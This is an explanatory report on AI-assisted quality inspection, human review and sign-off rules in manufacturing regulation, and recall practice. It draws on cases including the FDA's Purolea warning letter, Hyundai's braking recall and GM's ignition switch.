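| Threshold | Loose connections flagged | Loose connections missed | Good connections flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 198 (99%) | 2 | about 5,000 (0.5%) | 4% |
| Lenient | 190 (95%) | 10 | about 500 (0.05%) | 28% |

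Unless a later test catches them, the missed connections become escapes, or defects that leave the factory undetected. The strict threshold prevents eight of them but causes 4,500 more needless stops, or about 560 per defect. If each stop takes one operator 30 seconds, that is nearly five hours of work per defect, roughly the same as one of Barger's end-of-line repairs. The choice is therefore close for a radio connector, but the strict threshold is clearly better for a steering sensor connector. If every alert stops a line of 50 people, however, the lost time rises to more than 230 hours of work per defect. A plant should therefore set the threshold separately for each connection and send most alerts to the operator without stopping everyone else.

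This calculation assumes that operators act on every real alert. With the strict threshold, 25 of every 26 alerts are false, so an operator who clears them all without looking is right 96% of the time and saves 30 seconds on each. When the operator is wrong, the car has already moved on, and the operator may never find out. Operators therefore learn from needless stops to override alerts. The strict threshold catches only eight more defects than the lenient one, or 4% of its 198 real alerts. If the extra false alarms make operators dismiss about four percentage points more of the real alerts, as many loose connections get through as with the lenient threshold.

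Overall accuracy does not help in choosing, because a camera that passed every one of the million connections would still be 99.98% accurate. Ford (2026), in *Inside Ford China's "AI Vision" Revolution*, claims 99.9% accuracy for its phone-based stations. It also reports that the stations at its Hangzhou plant had inspected 840,000 components and caught nearly 100 potential defects. At 99.9% accuracy, they would have made about 840 mistakes, more than eight for every potential defect they caught. Ford does not give separate rates for misses and false alarms, which a plant would need.

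### Factory workers with a score and a heatmap

An experiment at a Siemens factory in Switzerland indicates how many real alerts workers dismiss. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave 48 workers 35 minutes to judge 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw a picture of a good board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking the suspected spot.

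| | Workers with the score only | Workers with the score and heatmap | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the success rates on good and defective boards) | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

The heatmaps didn't slow the workers down, as both groups took about five seconds per image. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in defects caught runs from 3.6 to 18.4 percentage points, so the benefit is probably real but its size is uncertain. No group worked without the AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether the AI itself helped.

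Workers who saw only the score caught 23 of the 28 defective boards on average, while the AI alone caught 26. The published averages imply that these workers approved at least 17% of the defective boards that the AI had correctly flagged. Workers with heatmaps still approved at least 7%. At those rates, operators using the strict threshold would approve 33 loose connections without heatmaps or 14 with them, far more than the two that the camera misses.

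The percentages for overruling the AI's mistakes rest on only five images, since the AI's accuracy implies two missed defects and three false alarms. The boards were also defective far more often than on a real line, and people miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare. Senoner and colleagues excluded eight of the original 56 workers, six for running out of time and two for approving every board. The exclusions followed rules set in advance, but a factory would particularly want to know about workers who approve everything.

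Heatmaps didn't help in the same way in a parallel experiment with 113 radiologists. The groups with and without heatmaps each found 90.4% of lung lesions, and the heatmap group overruled slightly fewer of the AI's errors (50.8% against 57.7%). Heatmaps may work better for circuit boards because a worker can compare the marked spot with the picture of a good board.

The closest newer work, *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026), is a factory pilot, not a randomised experiment. The team mounted a camera on a robot at a Turkish kitchen-hood factory. Checking a hood took 61 seconds instead of 82, the station needed one operator instead of three, and operators looked at the hood 82% less often. The defect detector was about 85% accurate. Most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, where lit button icons resembled defects. The team accepted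 this because an operator verifies every flagged area, but this check protects only against false alarms. An operator who looks at the hood less often has fewer chances to notice a defect that the camera missed. The pilot's four performance indicators cover workload, job satisfaction, staffing and time, so they don't show whether more defects got through.

### How inspection deteriorates

A camera that worked well when the plant installed it can get worse for several reasons, and only some are easy to see.

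New lighting, or a new supplier's glossier plastic, can make good parts look unfamiliar. *NFAD* (2026) explains that an anomaly detector then treats the change itself as a defect. On one of Ford's motor lines in China, reflections from copper pins blinded the cameras until engineers added red lighting. This raised the share of motors that got through the first time from 50% to 98%. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026), Efe and Temizel darkened or zoomed out some of the images in a standard test. The scores of two of the best detectors fell, one from 97.7% to 68.1% and the other from 96.4% to 62.3%. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random defective image as more suspicious than a random good one, so 50% is no better than guessing. A detector that they also trained on artificially edited images of defects fell only from 94.9%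 to 94.1%. *SPARC* (2026) cites a drop from 99.1% to 71.0% for another detector on a collection with changing backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints, but warns that the parts and defects differed too.

This problem usually appears as a jump in alerts starting with a particular batch or shift. The danger is that someone will loosen the threshold to reduce the alerts. Retraining the model on the new parts is better, but can make it worse on the old ones. *InCLAD* (2026), which tests detectors on a sequence of products, found that results depend on how the sequence is arranged as well as on the detector. Engineers therefore have to repeat the old tests after retraining.

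Defects absent from the training images give no such signal. Ford says its engineers need only 15 to 30 images to train a new model. Even if all 30 showed defects, a type that makes up 5% of defects would have a 21% chance of being absent. Anomaly detection helps because it doesn't need examples of each defect. Without it, staff learn of the gap from a later test or from customers.

The labels on the training images can also be wrong. Bend Bulletin's *Boeing overhauls quality controls* quotes a Boeing manager who said company data showed that inspections are "at best 87 percent effective" in spotting defects. If inspectors like these label the images, they will label at least 13% of the defective parts "good". A model that copied the inspectors perfectly would score 100% on a test that uses their labels and still miss the same defects. To find these defects, someone has to check the part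 itself, for example by pulling on the connector.

Reviewers can check the log for signs that operators are ignoring alerts or switching them off. These signs include alerts closed within a second or two, alerts closed without a recorded repair, one shift that dismisses far more alerts than the others, and a busy station that raises none.

### The Boeing 787 shims

In August 2020 Boeing had airlines ground eight 787s because of two flaws where sections of the rear fuselage join. One concerned the shims, thin pieces that fill the gaps between the sections. According to The Air Current, robots scan the surfaces with lasers and the system generates shims to fit.

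Accounts differ on what went wrong. Air Freight News' *Boeing’s latest 787 flaw puts most of fleet under scrutiny* quotes a letter in which Boeing told airlines that a software notification for shims above the maximum thickness "was not used". In The Seattle Times' *Boeing finds more 787 quality defects, broadens inspections* (2020), a Boeing spokesperson instead blamed software that failed to flag those shims. Aviation Week's *New Boeing 787 Fix Details Reveal Extent Of Gap Check Challenge*, citing documents, describes software that wrongly limited shims to 0.061 inches where the gaps needed thicker ones. So the case doesn't establish that anyone ignored a warning, and none of these accounts mentions AI.

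There is better evidence that Boeing trusted the process too much. The Air Current reported that, before the grounding, Boeing had argued it could cut 900 quality inspector positions over two years, partly because of new technology for making shims. People familiar with the matter said the quality system had failed to catch the errors. Boeing had extensive data on the shims but little on the second flaw, roughness in the fuselage skin, so it couldn't tell from its records how many other aircraft had that flaw.

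### Routine controls

A plant can test a camera on every shift by sending known-bad parts past it. These might be five connectors, each with a different fault, on a bracket that can't be fitted to a vehicle. The camera will miss at least one of the five on 97% of shifts if its catch rate has fallen from 99% to 50%, and on 67% of shifts if the rate has fallen to 80%. A camera that still catches 99% will also miss one on about one shift in 20, so a first miss should lead to a second test, and a miss on that test should stop the line. Some known-bad parts should also reach the operator's station unannounced, because testing the camera alone won't expose an operator who clears every alert.

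The test also limits how many vehicles the plant has to recheck. If the camera passed yesterday but fails today, engineers can start with the vehicles built in between. Without the test, they might have to go back months.

Randomly auditing passed parts, like rereading a sample of the steering checker's passes, is unlikely to catch a rare fault. With the strict threshold, a sample of 1,000 has a 0.2% chance of including a loose connection. Audits work much better when a new fault is common. If 2% of a new supplier's connectors come loose and the camera misses them all, checking 150 passed connectors gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The plant should therefore audit most heavily just after a change of supplier, lighting or model, and auditors should pull on the connectors instead of looking at the photographs again.

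The rule for stopping the line needs numbers that the plant has fixed in advance. A station that inspects 10,000 connections per shift with the lenient threshold should raise about seven alerts. If nothing has changed, it will raise 15 or more in about one shift in 200, and none in about one shift in 1,000. Either result should stop the line until someone has tested the camera. A shift with no alerts is easier to overlook because nobody complains about it.

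Ford has a process coach close each alert, which is a sensible safeguard because operators who are behind schedule can't clear their own. Neither the operator nor the coach should be able to change the threshold without a new test. The plant shouldn't count stops for camera tests against the shift's production target, or supervisors will have a reason to skip the tests.

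## Sign-off, records and what regulators require

When a process coach at Ford closes a camera alert, the record shows who cleared the vehicle. Design work and drug manufacturing have similar checkpoints, where work can't continue until someone with authority approves a document. A signature should mean that this person examined particular evidence and concluded from it that the item was acceptable.

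People who sign the same file can be attesting to different things. In the steering project, the engineer who reads a requirement signs that the design meets it. The engineer who traces a number to its source signs that the requirement suits this car. The manager who signs the approval file has done neither job, and can attest only that competent people did both and that no disagreement is unresolved. In the 80-ampere example, nobody had signed to confirm the number itself.

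### The FDA's letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab

In a US drug firm, the quality unit has the power to approve or reject procedures, specifications and batches. FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58*, dated 2 April 2026, concerns Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, whose quality unit was not doing this job. The firm made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. Investigators visited it from 28 to 30 October 2025.

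The owner told the investigators that the firm used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had created drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how workers make and check each batch. The firm had also distributed its drugs without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes products that meet their specifications. When the investigators pointed this out, the owner replied that the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement.

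The FDA cited the failure to review the AI-written documents as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c) and the missing process validation as a violation of 21 CFR 211.100. Reviewing the documents might not have exposed the missing validation, because a reviewer could have found every procedure accurate and still not noticed that an entire step was absent. To catch such an omission, the reviewer needs a list of legal requirements that did not come from the tool.

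The letter does not ban AI. If the firm resumes production and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent.

The other violations were at least as serious. Investigators found insects, filth and leaves in several areas, and a loading door that opened directly from the manufacturing space to the outdoors. The firm released finished drugs without testing them for microbes and relied on suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. It had not adequately tested ingredients at risk of a type of contamination that has killed people elsewhere. The quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The FDA also classified the shingles and herpes products as unapproved new drugs. The firm had stopped production, but some of its drugs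 were still on the market, and the FDA asked how the firm would verify them.

The case is weak evidence of how AI affects a well-run quality unit, since this firm neglected far more than its AI-written documents. The FDA did not identify an error in any of those documents or report harm to any patient. The letter is much better evidence of how the FDA assigns responsibility, because the owner's explanation did not excuse the violation.

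### How much review the FDA expects

Michael Davis, acting director of the FDA's drug centre, later made the same point about drug manufacturers in general. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes him as saying that an expert in the quality unit must clear any AI output before the firm acts on it. The article raises the question of how much review this requires. One possible standard would let a firm review less as it gathers evidence that the tool is reliable. Until the FDA accepts such a standard, quality staff have little reason to review less, since the agency could hold them responsible for the output they approve.

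Taken literally, "any output" includes a finding that nothing is wrong. On that reading, a drug manufacturer could not copy the steering supplier's plan, in which engineers read only a sample of the tool's passes on less severe requirements. A warning letter applies existing rules to one firm and is not a regulation, so the FDA might accept less review in another case. A firm that assumed so would be taking a risk.

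According to *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, existing US and EU rules for drug manufacturing do not specifically address AI. The firm argues that the rules are flexible enough to allow it, provided a manufacturer justifies and controls the tool like any other part of production.

### Medical devices and ISO 13485

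For medical devices, the duties come largely from ISO 13485:2016, an international standard for quality management. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) explains that the standard became part of the US rules on 2 February 2026, the same day the agency switched to a new inspection process. Where the standard conflicts with US law, the law prevails.

BSI's *Verification and validation* (2016), a set of slides from the British standards body, contains the clauses on design. The manufacturer must plan its verification in writing, including the methods, the acceptance criteria and, where appropriate, the reason for the sample size. It must keep records of the results, the conclusions and any necessary action. Before it puts a design change into effect, it must review, verify and approve the change, and validate it where appropriate. The records go into a design file for each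 type or family of device. Under these rules, if an AI agent thickens the wall of an infusion pump's housing, the change remains a proposal until the manufacturer has completed those steps.

An example from BSI shows why acceptance criteria have to be set before testing. After a factory move, a manufacturer planned to test 57 units and fail the process if any unit failed. It then made 200, of which four failed, and declared the process validated because 196 passes was more than 57. A 2% failure rate might have been acceptable under a different plan, but the manufacturer would have had to choose that plan before seeing the results.

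An engineer who repeats a failed language model check until the verdict changes can end up accepting a defective design. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of passing a defective design on each run, independently of earlier runs. The chance of at least one pass in five runs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the file contains only the last run, the approver sees a pass but not the failures before it. The verification plan should therefore fix the number of runs and how to combine their results, and the record should include every run.

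Clause 4.1.6 covers the checker itself. It requires manufacturers to validate software used in their quality management systems before first use and, as appropriate, after changes, with effort proportionate to the risk. The same requirement applies to language models and spreadsheets. FDA's software assurance guidance gives more detail for some of these uses.

Neither the verification clause nor the design-change clause specifies what a reviewer of an AI verdict should write down. The former US rule, which the Johner Institute quotes, required a designated person to review and approve the design requirements, with that person's signature and the date on record. The current US additions to ISO's record rules, in eCFR's *§ 820.35 Control of records*, list details that manufacturers must record about complaints, servicing and device identifiers. They add nothing for design verification, so a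 manufacturer has to decide for itself what a useful record of the reviewer's decision should contain.

### The EU's draft Annex 22

European regulators are writing rules specifically for AI in drug manufacturing. The six-page draft *Annex 22* would add them to the guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). Inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an organisation through which many countries' drug inspectorates cooperate.

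The draft covers critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that stay fixed during use and give identical outputs for identical inputs. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Firms may use them for non-critical work if qualified, trained staff are responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit the intended use.

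This is stricter than the FDA's position, at least on paper. A drug's specification clearly affects product quality, so the draft would probably rule out having a language model write one even if the quality unit reviewed every line, whereas the FDA would allow it with that review. A European firm might argue that a fully reviewed draft has no *direct* impact because a person makes the decision, and the text does not clearly settle the point.

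For models that the draft allows, a firm that does less testing because a person makes the final decision must describe that person's responsibility, monitor their training and consistency "like any other manual process", and keep records of the process. The firm could check the reviewer's consistency with planted defects, for example. Someone may have to review every output, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the firm tested the model.

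The draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that most organisations have never measured how often their own staff get the same task wrong.

The drafters may drop the limits on generative AI. The public consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026) notes from a February meeting with industry. At that meeting, trade associations asked for a more flexible approach that could allow language models in critical uses under strong risk controls. In May, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, said the drafters would consider basing the rule on a model's impact and the available safeguards instead of on whether its outputs vary (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*).

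At a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, EMA asked experts how reliably guardrails can prevent or catch fabricated data, how much human oversight firms would still need, and whether AI should be kept out of some critical decisions regardless of safeguards (*Good manufacturing practice*). Under the inspectors' work plan, described in *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, they are to send the European Commission a final text of Annex 22 by the end of 2026. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described it as a consultation draft.

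### Aircraft and cars

Aviation guidance mainly covers AI that people use in operation or that forms part of an aircraft system. According to Tan, a 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides applications into "assistance to human" and "human-AI teaming", then subdivides them by what the AI does and how much authority the user keeps. For software development tools, the FAA recognises DO-330, which dates from 2011 and has no separate category for language models. A firm that wants certification credit for an AI checker therefore has to qualify it under the ordinary levels.

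In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so no official approves a steering controller before it goes on sale. ISO 26262 is an industry standard that carmakers usually impose on suppliers by contract. Its clause on tools doesn't treat AI separately, and publishing the draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 would not make it law. The steering supplier will therefore have to justify its records mainly to its customer and assessor, and perhaps to a court or the safety regulator after an accident.

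### A record for one requirement

Tan observes that a team can review every AI contribution without recording who checked what, against which specification. The example below, with invented entries, shows what a usable record might look like for one of the steering project's severe requirements.

| Field | Entry | What it lets someone check later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement and version | No. 417, revision D: after a loss of control over the assistance, the motor shall be off within 100 ms, from −40 to +85 °C. Source of the limit: driver test 22, this car | Whether the requirement has changed since the review, and whether its number suits the car |
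| Tool and model version | Checker 3.2, model version, prompt 14, settings | Which measured miss rate applies |
| Input | Design description 7 and bench report 112, each with a digital fingerprint | Whether the tool had the right documents |
| Output | "Met. Measured shut-off time: 82 ms." Full text of every run | What the tool actually reported |
| Reviewer's own finding | "Not shown. Report 112 has no test at −40 °C." Locked before the tool's verdict appeared | Whether the reviewer formed an independent view |
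| Disagreement | Tool: met. Reviewer: not shown. Sent to a third engineer | Whether someone dealt with the doubt |
| Decision | "Not met. New test at −40 °C: 109 ms. Design change needed." | What evidence settled the question |
| Names and times | J. Brandt, 10 March, 14:02–14:13. M. Keller, 12 March, 09:40 | Who had authority, and how long the review took |

The software can fill in most of this, including the times, which nobody should be able to edit. Brandt writes one or two sentences. The supplier has to store the tool's output because it may not be possible to reproduce later. The wording may change the next time the model is run, or the provider may have withdrawn that version.

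A file that contains only "Reviewed and approved, J. Brandt, 10 March" doesn't show whether Brandt spent 11 minutes with the bench report, accepted the tool's result in five seconds, or read revision C by mistake. If a car's steering motor later shuts off too slowly in winter, an investigator can tell from it who signed but not what went wrong in the review.

Errors also take longer to correct when the supplier keeps only signatures. Suppose the supplier learns that prompt 14 made the checker overlook temperature ranges. With full records, the supplier can list the requirements that the checker passed with that prompt. If there are 240, rereading them takes 40 hours. Without those records, the supplier may have to reread all 2,000 requirements, which would take about 333 hours.

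For less severe requirements, engineers don't read most of the items the tool passes. For each unread item, the reviewer's finding field should state that no person read it. The manager who approved this arrangement should sign for the item and cite the tool's measured miss rate, because an engineer's name would falsely indicate that the engineer had reviewed it.

A complete record can still support a wrong decision. For example, the record for the 80-ampere requirement could have every field filled in and show that a real disagreement about how long the test lasted was properly settled, even though the final decision was wrong.

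### Responsibility for errors that a reviewer could not see

The argument for mandatory sign-off is that somebody has to answer for the product. Drapeau argues that a person can share the work with a model but not the signature. The FDA's treatment of Purolea is the best support for this view. If a firm could avoid responsibility by blaming its AI agent's omissions, it would have less reason to employ someone who knows the rules. The FDA already treats contractors the same way, as extensions of the manufacturer.

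The objection is that the person who signs may have had no realistic chance of catching the error. Drapeau, who supports human accountability, concedes much of this. A reviewer sees a finished document without a reliable account of how the model produced it, and the model can be equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, describes in Pharmaceutical Online how a European drug company used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from approved procedures or expected results. The quality team approved each rating, and each one looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the client later compared sites, they found that one site had never received a high rating. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When a report lacked words common in that data, such as "sterile", the tool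 rated the deviation low or medium, although some should have been high.

Bhandari doesn't name the company or give figures, so nobody else can check the account, but simple arithmetic shows how the reviewers could have missed the pattern. If one deviation in five is normally high-risk, a single lower rating is unremarkable, but 20 in a row would occur by chance only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). Someone who saw all 20 together would have had good reason to investigate, even though a packaging site might really have fewer serious deviations. The people who approved them one at a time had much less evidence of a problem. The company responded by requiring a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site that was not in its training data.

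Both sides have a point, because assigning responsibility for an error doesn't make anyone better at finding it. Drapeau would approve a reviewer only for a particular system, version and use, after testing whether that reviewer catches known kinds of failure. One test is to alter an important fact and see whether the reviewer notices under realistic time pressure. If the system changes, the firm has to reassess the reviewer too.

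Such a test makes it fairer to hold reviewers responsible, but one reviewer can't answer for a pattern across hundreds of items or for a schedule that someone else set. In the steering project, Brandt should sign for reading requirement 417 and the bench report. The manager should sign for the ten minutes allowed per requirement, the decision to leave passes unread, and having someone compare results across the project. If engineers who follow the procedure under those conditions catch only 71% of defects, the manager accepted that rate by approving the plan, and Brandt shouldn't be held solely responsible for the misses.

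## From a missed defect to a recall

When a defect gets past the checker, the reviewer and the person who signs, a customer usually finds it. The manufacturer then has to recognise that scattered complaints describe one fault, decide whether the fault is dangerous, and repair products that may be spread across a continent. For a car sold in the United States, the work normally runs in this order:

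1. Owners complain to a dealer, to the carmaker or to NHTSA, and dealers file warranty claims for the parts they replace.
2. An analyst notices that one model or part appears more often than it should.
3. Engineers collect failed parts and try to reproduce the fault.
4. A committee decides whether the car has a defect that affects safety.
5. The carmaker reports the defect to NHTSA.
6. It writes to the owners.
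7. Dealers repair the cars, or the carmaker sends new software to them.
8. The carmaker checks that the repair works and that every car received it.

The fourth step takes the most judgement, and companies can delay it for a long time.

### Hyundai's braking software

In May 2026 Hyundai recalled 421,078 Tucsons and Santa Cruz pickups because they could brake suddenly when the driver saw no reason for it. Hyundai's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), gives the history. Hyundai opened an investigation in January 2025 after an owner complained to NHTSA. Its staff first reproduced the braking on 19 June, in the company's own fleet. NHTSA asked about similar complaints in September. After months of track tests, Hyundai proposed a service campaign in March 2026, a repair programme without the legal status of a recall. After NHTSA responded, Hyundai's safety committee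 decided on 11 May to issue a recall.

By then Hyundai had 376 reports, including four crashes in which another car rear-ended a Hyundai, with four alleged injuries. It had begun building cars with revised software in March, two months before deciding on the recall.

Insurance Journal's *Hyundai to Recall Over 421,000 US Vehicles Over Software Brake Issue* (2026) attributed the braking to a "software error". Hyundai's filing instead described the camera software as "conservatively tuned" to detect an imminent crash from speed, distance and what the driver is doing. The repair makes the car brake closer to the moment drivers expect. The software may therefore have met its requirements. If so, a checker that compared it with those requirements would have passed it, and only validation with ordinary drivers in traffic could have exposed the problem.

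### The legal deadlines

US rules set different time limits for vehicles, medical devices and aircraft:

| What the company must do | What starts the clock | Time limit | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report a vehicle safety defect to NHTSA | The company determines that the defect exists | 5 working days | 49 CFR Part 573 |
| Write to vehicle owners | The company files that report | 60 days | 49 CFR Part 577 |
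| Send NHTSA early-warning data | The end of each quarter | 60 days | 49 CFR Part 579 |
| Tell NHTSA about a foreign recall of similar vehicles | The company decides on the foreign recall | 5 working days | 49 CFR Part 579 |
| Report a medical device correction or removal to the FDA | The company begins the correction or removal | 10 working days | 21 CFR Part 806 |
| Report certain aircraft failures to the FAA | The company determines that the failure occurred | 24 hours | 14 CFR 21.3 |

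Hyundai filed on 18 May, the fifth and last working day allowed after its decision, and planned to send the owners' letters on 17 July, the end of the 60 days allowed after filing. But the earliest of its 376 reports dated from October 2024, more than 18 months before the decision, so the five-day limit applied to only a small part of the delay.

If a company doesn't yet have every detail that Part 573 requires, it files what it knows and adds the rest later. If it has no repair ready after 60 days, it sends owners a warning and writes again when the repair is available. Part 573 also requires quarterly progress reports. It bars the sale of new vehicles with the defect, according to NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020).

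Part 579 is meant to help NHTSA notice a problem before the company reports it. Large carmakers must send in counts of warranty claims, complaints and field reports, along with claims involving deaths and injuries. NHTSA (2002) included customer satisfaction campaigns in the rule because a company may use one to repair a dangerous fault without calling it a recall.

For medical devices, Part 806 covers corrections and removals that a company makes to reduce a health risk, or to remedy a violation that may create one. The company must keep a record of other corrections and removals but need not report them. The FDA then assigns the recall to a class:

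- Class I: using the device has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. An infusion pump that can deliver ten times the dose would belong here.
- Class II: the device may cause temporary or reversible harm, or there is a remote chance of serious harm.
- Class III: the device is unlikely to cause harm.

In aviation, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive in response to a manufacturer's report. The directive specifies the inspection or repair and how soon it must happen, such as before the next flight or within 500 flying hours. Unlike a car owner, who can ignore a recall letter, an aircraft operator is legally bound by the directive and may not fly an aircraft that doesn't comply.

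### The General Motors ignition switch

In a case that did not involve AI, General Motors recalled a deadly ignition switch in February 2014, almost 12 years after an engineer approved it. The original failure was the engineer's decision to approve a switch that had already failed its tests.

GM's specification called for a torque of 20 newton-centimetres (N-cm), plus or minus 5, to turn the key from "run" to "accessory". Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* (2014) summarises the engineering findings of Anton Valukas, the lawyer who investigated the case for GM. In February 2002 an engineer at the supplier, Delphi, reported a torque as low as 9.5 N-cm and warned that increasing it could crack parts and harm the electrical function. GM's engineer for the switch, Raymond DeGiorgio, put the electrical performance first and approved the weak switch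 for production. It appeared in the Saturn Ion, then in the Chevrolet Cobalt and four other models. Valukas told the US Senate that the colleagues who investigated the Cobalt didn't learn of this approval until 2013 (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014).

Slides that General Motors (2014) prepared for its recall committee show why the lower limit mattered. A loaded key ring weighed 92 grams. When a test car hit a pothole at 25 mph, its interior accelerated at up to 13.1 times gravity, which would make the keys pull like a 1.2-kilogram weight. A 10 N-cm switch turns under 0.8 to 0.9 kilograms, whereas one at the 15 N-cm limit needs 1.2 to 1.4. The pothole would turn the 10 N-cm switch, but probably not one that just met the specification. The calculation is approximate because the test car was a different model. GM also suspected that drivers' knees were hitting the keys.

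When the key turned, the engine stopped, the driver lost power assistance for steering and braking, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. GM's engineers knew about the stalling by 2004 but treated it as an inconvenience because they did not realise that the key's position also disabled the airbags. In October 2004, GM opened a problem report about keys turning while people were driving. It closed the report without action, using a code that meant the part met requirements. Delphi's measurements showed that it did not, so the report would have misled anyone who consulted it later.

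In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger spring and plunger. Delphi had designed this version five years earlier, according to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014). But DeGiorgio kept the old part number, so GM's records listed the two versions as the same switch.

This misled GM's own investigators for years. They had 248 reports that might involve a turning key in 2005 cars, 22 in 2007 cars and 2 in 2008 cars, but found no mechanical reason for the drop in the records. According to Fortune (2014), when a safety engineer asked DeGiorgio in 2009 whether the switch had changed, he said that nothing had changed that would affect the problem. In 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took old and new switches apart and saw the difference, but GM took another ten months to recall the cars.

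The recall then grew quickly. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) lists 619,122 vehicles on 7 February, another 748,024 on 25 February and a further 823,788 on 28 March. The last group were newer cars that might have received an old switch during a repair. GM admitted that it had broken the five-day rule and paid $35 million, then the maximum penalty. In 2015 it forfeited another $900 million to settle criminal charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges* counts the delay from spring 2012, when GM staff had connected the switch with the airbags, and puts it at about 20 months. A company therefore can't make the delay start later by postponing the committee meeting. GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by the time of the settlement, and other counts are much higher.

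The consent order also forbids GM from delaying a recall decision until it finds the precise cause or a remedy. Separately, GM stopped letting a single person order a part change, according to WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety ‘Failures,’ But Questions Remain*.

### Late recalls and failed repairs

A late recall can be expensive even when the defect is less dramatic, as it was when some of Ford's rearview cameras failed. CBS News' *Ford agrees to pay up to $165 million penalty* reports that NHTSA contacted Ford about complaints in July 2020, and that in August Ford showed the agency data with high failure rates for many 2020 models. Ford recalled 620,246 vehicles that September and about 24,000 more in 2022 and 2024. NHTSA concluded that Ford had acted too slowly and had given it inaccurate or incomplete information, and Ford agreed to pay a penalty of up to $165 million.

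In the consent order of November 2024, NHTSA set Ford's penalty at $165 million, about $256 for each recalled vehicle. Ford had to pay $65 million at once and spend $45 million on work the order required, and NHTSA deferred the other $55 million. The work includes tracking components by individual vehicle and reviewing three years of earlier recalls to see whether each one covered enough vehicles, a review that good records would have made cheaper.

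A recall can also fail at the last step, the repair. Ford repeated roughly 40 software recalls in 2025 after an audit found no robust way to confirm that the new software was in the vehicles, according to Noble's *Ford had a record-breaking recall year*. Gardner Business Media's *Redesigned GM Ignition Switch Didn’t Meet Specs* reports that Delphi told Congress most of the redesigned switches measured 15 N-cm or less. Many may therefore still have been below the specification.

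The manufacturer should test a repair under the conditions in which customers met the fault, confirm that it has been installed in each car, and keep counting complaints. Counting takes patience when complaints are rare. Hyundai had about nine reports for every 10,000 vehicles. If its new software did nothing, the first 1,000 repaired cars would produce about one report over a similar period, so no reports from them would be weak evidence that the repair worked. Ruling out, at the 95% level, that the repair had no effect would take about 3,400 repaired cars without a report, assuming owners are as willing to complain after a repair as before it.

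### Looking for defects in complaint data

In a 2026 conference paper, *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry*, Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues tried to automate the second step, noticing a pattern. They used about two million complaints to NHTSA and far fewer posts from two car-repair forums.

Raw counts would mostly pick out popular cars, so the method works with shares. Suppose 30% of the complaints about one model concern its electrical system, compared with 12% for all cars. The program turns a gap like this into a standardised difference D, then multiplies it by the logarithm of the number of complaints C in the past year:

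δ = log(C) · D

The logarithm gives more weight to a gap that many complaints support, without letting the largest models dominate. The program converts δ into a probability between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is normal, and averages it over 180 days. It flags an event when the average exceeds 0.65 with 99% confidence. It merges flagged periods less than a year apart and drops events with too few complaints. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then summarises the complaints for a human reader but does not affect which events are flagged.

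As printed, the formula compares a model's share of all electrical complaints with the electrical system's share of all complaints, which would give popular cars higher results. Dividing the model's electrical complaints by its own total, as in the example above, would avoid this. The 99% confidence level is also probably too high, because each day's figure covers the previous year and so includes nearly all the same complaints as the figure for the day before.

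The program produced 15,811 events. Jones and colleagues checked the program in detail on one case, GM's ignition switches. They took 24 models from eight GM recalls and looked for electrical events whose summaries mentioned ignition. The program had flagged 19 of the 24 models an average of 7.43 years before their recalls.

That average overstates the program's performance, because the 24 models include many besides the six that had the switch DeGiorgio approved. One of the longest warnings, for the Pontiac Grand Prix in February 2001, came before that switch was in production. The better evidence comes from the Ion, which the program flagged in May 2004, and the Cobalt, which it flagged in June 2006 after 29 complaints in a year. GM would have learned little even from these alerts, since its engineers already knew about the stalling. The alerts could have helped NHTSA, which investigated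 the Cobalt's power steering in 2009 without finding the switch defect.

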